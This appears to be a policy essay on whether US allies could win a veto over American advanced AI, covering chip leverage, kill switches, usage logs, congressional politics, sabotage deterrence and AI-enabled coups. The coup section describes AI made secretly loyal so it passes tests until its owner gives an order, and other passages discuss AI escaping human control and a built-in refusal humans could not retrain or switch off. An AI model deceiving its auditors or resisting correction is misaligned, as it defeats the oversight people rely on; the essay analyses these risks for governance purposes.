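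In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI advanced. They would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They would also host data centres for the AI companies, use AI widely, buy large stakes in the companies and support American foreign policy, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. Forethought thinks access alone might keep them prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to create wealth, and most of these are outside the United States.

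The plan also calls for middle powers to be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China if Washington refuses them access. This is a threat because the United States wants to beat China to superintelligence and might not manage it without allied help. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider, but sees pleading for access as the only alternative.

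Later, once governments understood what was at stake, middle powers would demand kill switches on American data centres, because Washington might otherwise keep its promises only until it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. The allies could use the switches to destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew their access.

The second stage is a backup in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. Middle powers would use their remaining leverage to ensure that superintelligence refused to help either the United States or China crush them. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. On an optimistic view, the United States would give up little by agreeing to this, since it has little desire to conquer its allies.

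Forethought has serious doubts about this stage. The refusal would be binding only if the Americans couldn't retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb its computers. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which might "seem insane to the US". Allies couldn't verify this by inspecting the AI's training. They would have to judge whether people could still overpower the AI, which is more like predicting the winner of a civil war. Forethought expects a gradual handover at best, with no clear point after which people could no longer take back control.

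Most of the plan concerns allies' access to American AI rather than their consent to its use. The kill switches would punish the United States for cutting off its allies, but would not give them a say over how it used its own AI. Allies could use the same leverage to seek a say, but they might have to accept worse access in return. Britain faced a similar choice in 1948 and gave up its veto in exchange for technical information.

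### Does the owner need its allies?

If any ally has leverage over American AI, it should be the Netherlands, home of ASML. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their talks from 2022 to 2024, when the United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling some of its older chipmaking machines to China.

The Dutch seemed to do well out of the export controls on China. The United States restricted its own companies first, in October 2022, and called this a down payment. The Netherlands imposed controls in June 2023 but let ASML keep shipping machines under licence, and China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

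The interviews suggest that the Dutch had much less leverage than this. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after American officials noticed the surge in sales. The United States could also have claimed legal control over the machines from the start, because they depend on American technology. One former official called this power a "pistol on the table". American officials held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and no interviewee mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

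ASML relies on the United States for essential parts. The light source for its most advanced machines comes from San Diego, and ASML makes those machines under a licence from the American government. Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger state can't easily replace the supply, would lose more than the supplier if the supply stopped, and can't quickly force the supplier to give in by retaliating.

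A government may not even control the companies on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between hosting a company's headquarters and hosting its factories, and find that neither is enough to establish government control. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is linked to production there. The Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China.

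The best answer to this evidence is that the stakes were lower. The dispute was about sales to China, and the Dutch didn't threaten to cut off the United States. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that control of a scarce supply is most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives. The allies could also act together, since a group that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be much harder to replace or punish than one country. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a similar argument for collective action.

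But a group is harder to hold together, especially around a threat to supply China. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be arming the country they most fear, and Washington knows this. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while tension remained over the restrictions in the American MATCH Act (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*). Even the ally with the strongest position in the supply chain preferred to bargain from inside the American group. Its leverage is probably enough to win better terms of access, but a veto over American policy would require much more.

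### Can the allies bargain in time?

A chip embargo would take years to work. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Suppose that the allies cut off all new chips to the United States, that the American stock stayed constant, and that China's doubled every year. China would catch up after

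log₂(75 ÷ 15) ≈ 2.3 years

or about two years and four months. That would be a serious threat if AI advanced slowly. If a lead of a few months proved decisive, the United States could ignore it.

Rapid progress therefore makes allied chips more valuable but gives the allies less time to exploit them. Allied governments are also unlikely to risk a breach with Washington until they are convinced that AI threatens their independence, and by then the Americans may need them less. Forethought agrees that the allies' leverage will shrink as they wait.

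However, the American restrictions of June 2026 alarmed allied governments early, while the United States still needed their factories. The allies could start with modest requests. Forethought suggests asking to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the American government, and pressing for military AI that obeys international law. Washington could grant these requests without giving anyone a veto, and they would make later ones seem less strange. But allies can also lose an early promise, as Britain did once the Americans wanted it back.

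### Can they lock it in?

Washington could disable any kill switch on American soil, or move the work to data centres without one. An ally wouldn't strictly need a switch to stop the work, because data centres are easy to attack. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

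But Iran was already at war with the United States. If Britain destroyed a data centre in Virginia, it would be attacking the country it relies on for defence. A British prime minister might conceivably threaten such an attack if national survival depended on access to AI, but the threat would be hard to believe if the United States had only used a model in a way that Britain disliked.

Building restraint into the AI would avoid the need for such threats. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers whether the United States could reassure China by designing its AI to refuse to overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI that lacks the same rule. He thinks Washington might be reluctant to accept that constraint. Washington trusts its allies more than it trusts China, but it would give up the same freedom by making this commitment to them.

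Copying a model makes any lock on it less useful, because a rule enforced in one data centre doesn't bind a copy in another. The best counterargument is that running a copy at scale takes a great deal of computing power, which Delaney notes is still very centralised. Allies could monitor a few dozen enormous sites more easily than search for a stolen file. Monitoring would help against a large AI workforce run in secret, but much less against a small group that needed one model for one cyberattack.

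### Thousands of uses a day

In 1945 the United States could ask Britain once for its consent to use the atomic bomb. A military may use the same AI model to summarise intelligence, suggest targets and plan supplies on the same day, far too often for an ally to approve each use. If the ally gave general permission instead, it would have few decisions left to veto.

Allies could try to negotiate a veto over changes to the rules for using an AI, rather than over each use. For example, the owner might need their consent before letting an AI choose targets without human approval. Such changes are rare enough for governments to negotiate, but the allies would also need to know whether the owner was following the rules.

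The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children on 28 February 2026, shows how difficult it can be to know how a military has used an AI model. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using a platform that ran Anthropic's Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He said the use had not broken the company's policies, because a person made the final decision. Before the war, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon.

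Congress also had trouble finding out what had happened. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee passed a bill limiting the defence secretary's travel funds until he released the investigation into the strike. A foreign government would normally be even less likely to see the evidence than the company that made the model or the senators who controlled the Pentagon's budget.

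Better records would solve part of this problem. The computers that run a model can log who used it and for what, and an agreement could let allied inspectors read some of the logs. The inspectors would usually see the logs too late to stop an operation, but the allies could object to the next one, and an owner that expected to be found out would have more to lose by cheating. However, the logs the allies most needed would contain military secrets, so the owner would want to withhold them.

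### Would Congress agree?

When Senator Vandenberg learned of Britain's right of consent in 1947, he threatened to attach conditions to American aid. A veto over AI might anger Congress more, because it would let foreign ministers restrict a technology that American companies, hospitals and government offices, as well as the armed forces, use every day.

Congress might accept a narrow allied veto if it distrusted the president. Members who can't find out how the Pentagon uses AI could welcome an agreement that gave allies the right to ask. The agreement could also be reciprocal, apply to only a few dangerous acts, and expire unless Congress renewed it. But Congress could instead give itself the right to approve those acts, and most members would surely prefer that to sharing power with foreign governments.

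Allied governments could try to avoid Congress by dealing with AI companies directly. A company might promise access in exchange for data centres, or agree not to release a model's weights without allied approval. These contracts would be much easier to sign than a treaty, but they would not bind the American government. The letter of June 2026 showed how quickly that government could make a company stop serving foreigners.

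### Which danger would a veto address?

The 1943 consent clause covered use against third parties but not use at home. AI could be far more useful than a bomb to a government trying to control its own population, so an agreement copied from 1943 would leave out one of the main dangers.

| Danger | What the allies would have to stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on another country | A military operation that relies on AI | Learning in time that AI is involved |
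| Coercion of the allies themselves | A cut-off or an attack | They may be too weak to enforce a refusal |
| A seizure of power at home | Many steps that may look lawful | The person seizing power may control the government |
| An AI escaping human control | A reckless training run or release | Recognising the danger beforehand |

A veto is best suited to preventing an AI from escaping control. Large training runs are fairly rare, and the owner state would also suffer in a disaster, so its government has some reason to listen. If its own experts were divided, an allied refusal might delay the run. A seizure of power would be much harder to prevent with a veto, because the person the allies are trying to stop wants it to happen.

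### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why this danger might grow even in established democracies. Coup leaders have always needed other people, above all soldiers, to obey them. Advanced AI could remove that need in three ways.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. Someone could also make AI secretly loyal to one person, so that it passed its tests and served the government normally until that person gave an order. The head of an AI company would be well placed to do this, especially if AI systems had replaced the employees who might have noticed. Finally, a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers.

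A coup could happen without robot soldiers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president takes personal control of the most advanced AI on national security grounds. He uses it to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He then blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Many of the early steps could look like ordinary, if aggressive, politics.

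Allies have good reason to worry about a power grab in a country that leads the world in AI by a wide margin, because whoever seized power there might be able to dominate every other country. Forethought recommends spreading decisions among several countries and cites the Quebec Agreement as a model. It also recommends that allied nations, ideally, help oversee any project that combines all of a country's frontier AI development.

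### Could allies stop a coup?

Allies could do most about a plot inside an AI company, because the owner's government would want to stop it too. Allied experts could join audits that check models for secret loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code used to train it. Allies could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its weights. If someone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. It would not reveal a loyalty added during training, and auditors might miss that too if the company's AI was far better than the auditors' own.

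A head of government would be much harder to stop. He could reject an allied refusal as foreign interference, and he would command the forces guarding the data centres. His supporters might rally to him for defying foreigners. The allies would also have to conclude that he was attempting a coup before his own courts and legislature had settled whether he had broken the law. Governments that relied on his country for their defence would be tempted to wait.

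Even so, an allied check might prevent some attempts to seize power. Forethought points out that many people who could seize power may do so only if it is easy. Allied staff inside a project would make a secret plot riskier, because the plotters would have more people to deceive or remove. A determined president could eventually break this safeguard, but it might still deter a less determined one or give a president's opponents time to organise.

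Allies might help more by having equally good AI themselves. A leader with exclusive access could break into networks that nobody else knew how to defend. If allied governments had similar models, they could find the same weaknesses and warn the people at risk. They could do this without a recognised right to veto what happened in another country.

### What a veto would cost

An allied veto could delay useful work as well as dangerous work, and a rival outside the agreement wouldn't have to wait. A week's delay could matter a lot if the owner is only a few months ahead, though it matters little if the lead is years. As with the NATO fleet, giving more governments a veto increases the chance that one of them will block a decision, particularly when the case for it is uncertain.

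Sharing control also gives more people a chance to leak secrets. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious leak, independently of the others. With one government the risk is 2 percent a year, and with nine it is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

The more an ally learns about a model in order to use its veto well, the more it can leak. Americans have good reason to remember this risk, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. An ally could hold part of a key without ever seeing the model, which would reduce the risk, but it would then have to trust the owner's description of what it was approving.

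Allies might also misuse a veto for unrelated purposes. The Dutch government could refuse to approve a medical AI until Washington relaxed its export rules on ASML, or a government facing an election could block a safe model to please voters who disliked America. An agreement could reduce this misuse by listing the acceptable reasons for refusal and requiring several allies to refuse together, but both conditions would also make it easier for the owner to proceed despite a justified objection.

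Forethought recognises that strong middle powers could cause other problems. More independent powers might mean more wars, more races to develop dangerous technology and more difficulty preventing biological weapons. Alerting these countries to superintelligence might also speed up its development. But the world would be less dependent on one country's political system. That seems the strongest reason to accept some added risk, since the American system could fail just when its AI was most powerful.

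### Building a separate model

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier AI together. They argue that these countries otherwise face dependency if they adopt American or Chinese models, or weakness if they don't. They note that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They project that the hardware for the largest training cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028, which a group of rich states could afford.

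The allies have far less computing power than the United States, though. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 members together had 79,000, or 7 percent as many. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. But a new project would probably depend on American-designed chips, so Washington could obstruct it. South Korea's national AI project, for example, depends on Nvidia chips leased from Korean cloud companies. Forethought advises middle powers against starting their own project because it thinks they would struggle to catch up.

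Chatham House describes a cheaper option, in which a country specialises in one part of the supply chain and becomes hard to do without. Either strategy could protect the allies' access to AI, but neither would give them a veto over American AI, just as Britain's own bomb gave it no control over American bombs. A separate model would give the allies an alternative if Washington cut them off, which would make it easier for them to refuse American requests.

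### A coalition against superintelligence

Some advocates want a coalition of middle powers to stop any country, including the United States, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in chips and AI with countries outside the coalition. They would add sanctions as an outsider came closer to superintelligence and, in an extreme case, claim a right to use force in self-defence. One version would take effect once the members had at least a fifth of both the world's GDP and its population.

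Such a coalition could begin without the owner state's permission, which is its main advantage over a veto. It could also press China and the United States at the same time, so that neither had to stop alone. But early members would suffer much of the economic damage, and Washington could offer some of them better terms if they left. If a superpower thought it was within months of a decisive lead, it might accept the sanctions and keep going.

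### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres. They think a country could not easily avoid such attacks by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long.

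Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, given the steps before it. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through attacks, and 60 percent on the United States backing down. Together these give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

His first main objection is that no clear line separates acceptable progress from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on what would provoke an attack, but AI improves gradually, so any limit would be open to dispute. His other main objection is that the United States might spread its training across many sites or protect its sites better.

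Allies are badly placed to use this strategy themselves. Japan, for example, would be attacking its protector, while China might risk a conflict to avoid American domination. The threat of Chinese sabotage could still help allies indirectly if it made Washington more willing to accept inspections and limits. But allies would have no control over when China attacked, and it might hit some of their own data centres.

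### From most to least credible

A veto is credible if the owner state might agree to it, or can't prevent it, and if it would still work once the owner wanted to ignore it. On that basis, the possible vetoes rank roughly as follows:

1. Use of computers on allied soil. The host needs nobody's permission to enforce a refusal, but the owner can usually run the model elsewhere, so this veto is reliable but narrow.
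2. Release of a jointly developed model's weights. A public release is rare, visible and impossible to reverse, so the owner has its own reasons for caution. Allies could hold part of the key, although they couldn't rule out other copies.
3. Very large training runs. They need huge sites and a steady supply of chips, which gives allies some notice and some leverage. The allies would have to act together, and the owner would probably agree only if it feared the run too or its rivals accepted similar limits.
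4. AI-assisted attacks on other countries. The owner could promise to seek consent for a short list of operations, such as a cyberattack on another country's power grid. It would probably keep the promise while it valued the alliance, but allies might learn of a breach only afterwards.
5. Continued operation of the owner's AI. A kill switch could stop almost everything at once. For that reason the owner is unlikely to install one, and an ally would hardly dare to use it.
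6. A permanent refusal built into the AI. If it worked, it could protect the allies long after they had lost their leverage. Nobody knows how to make it irreversible or prove that it is, and the AI would hold the veto instead of the allies.
7. Use of AI against the owner's own citizens. Much of this would consist of ordinary requests that no ally could see or easily distinguish from normal government work. If the head of government was responsible, the allies would be asking him to respect a veto on his own seizure of power.
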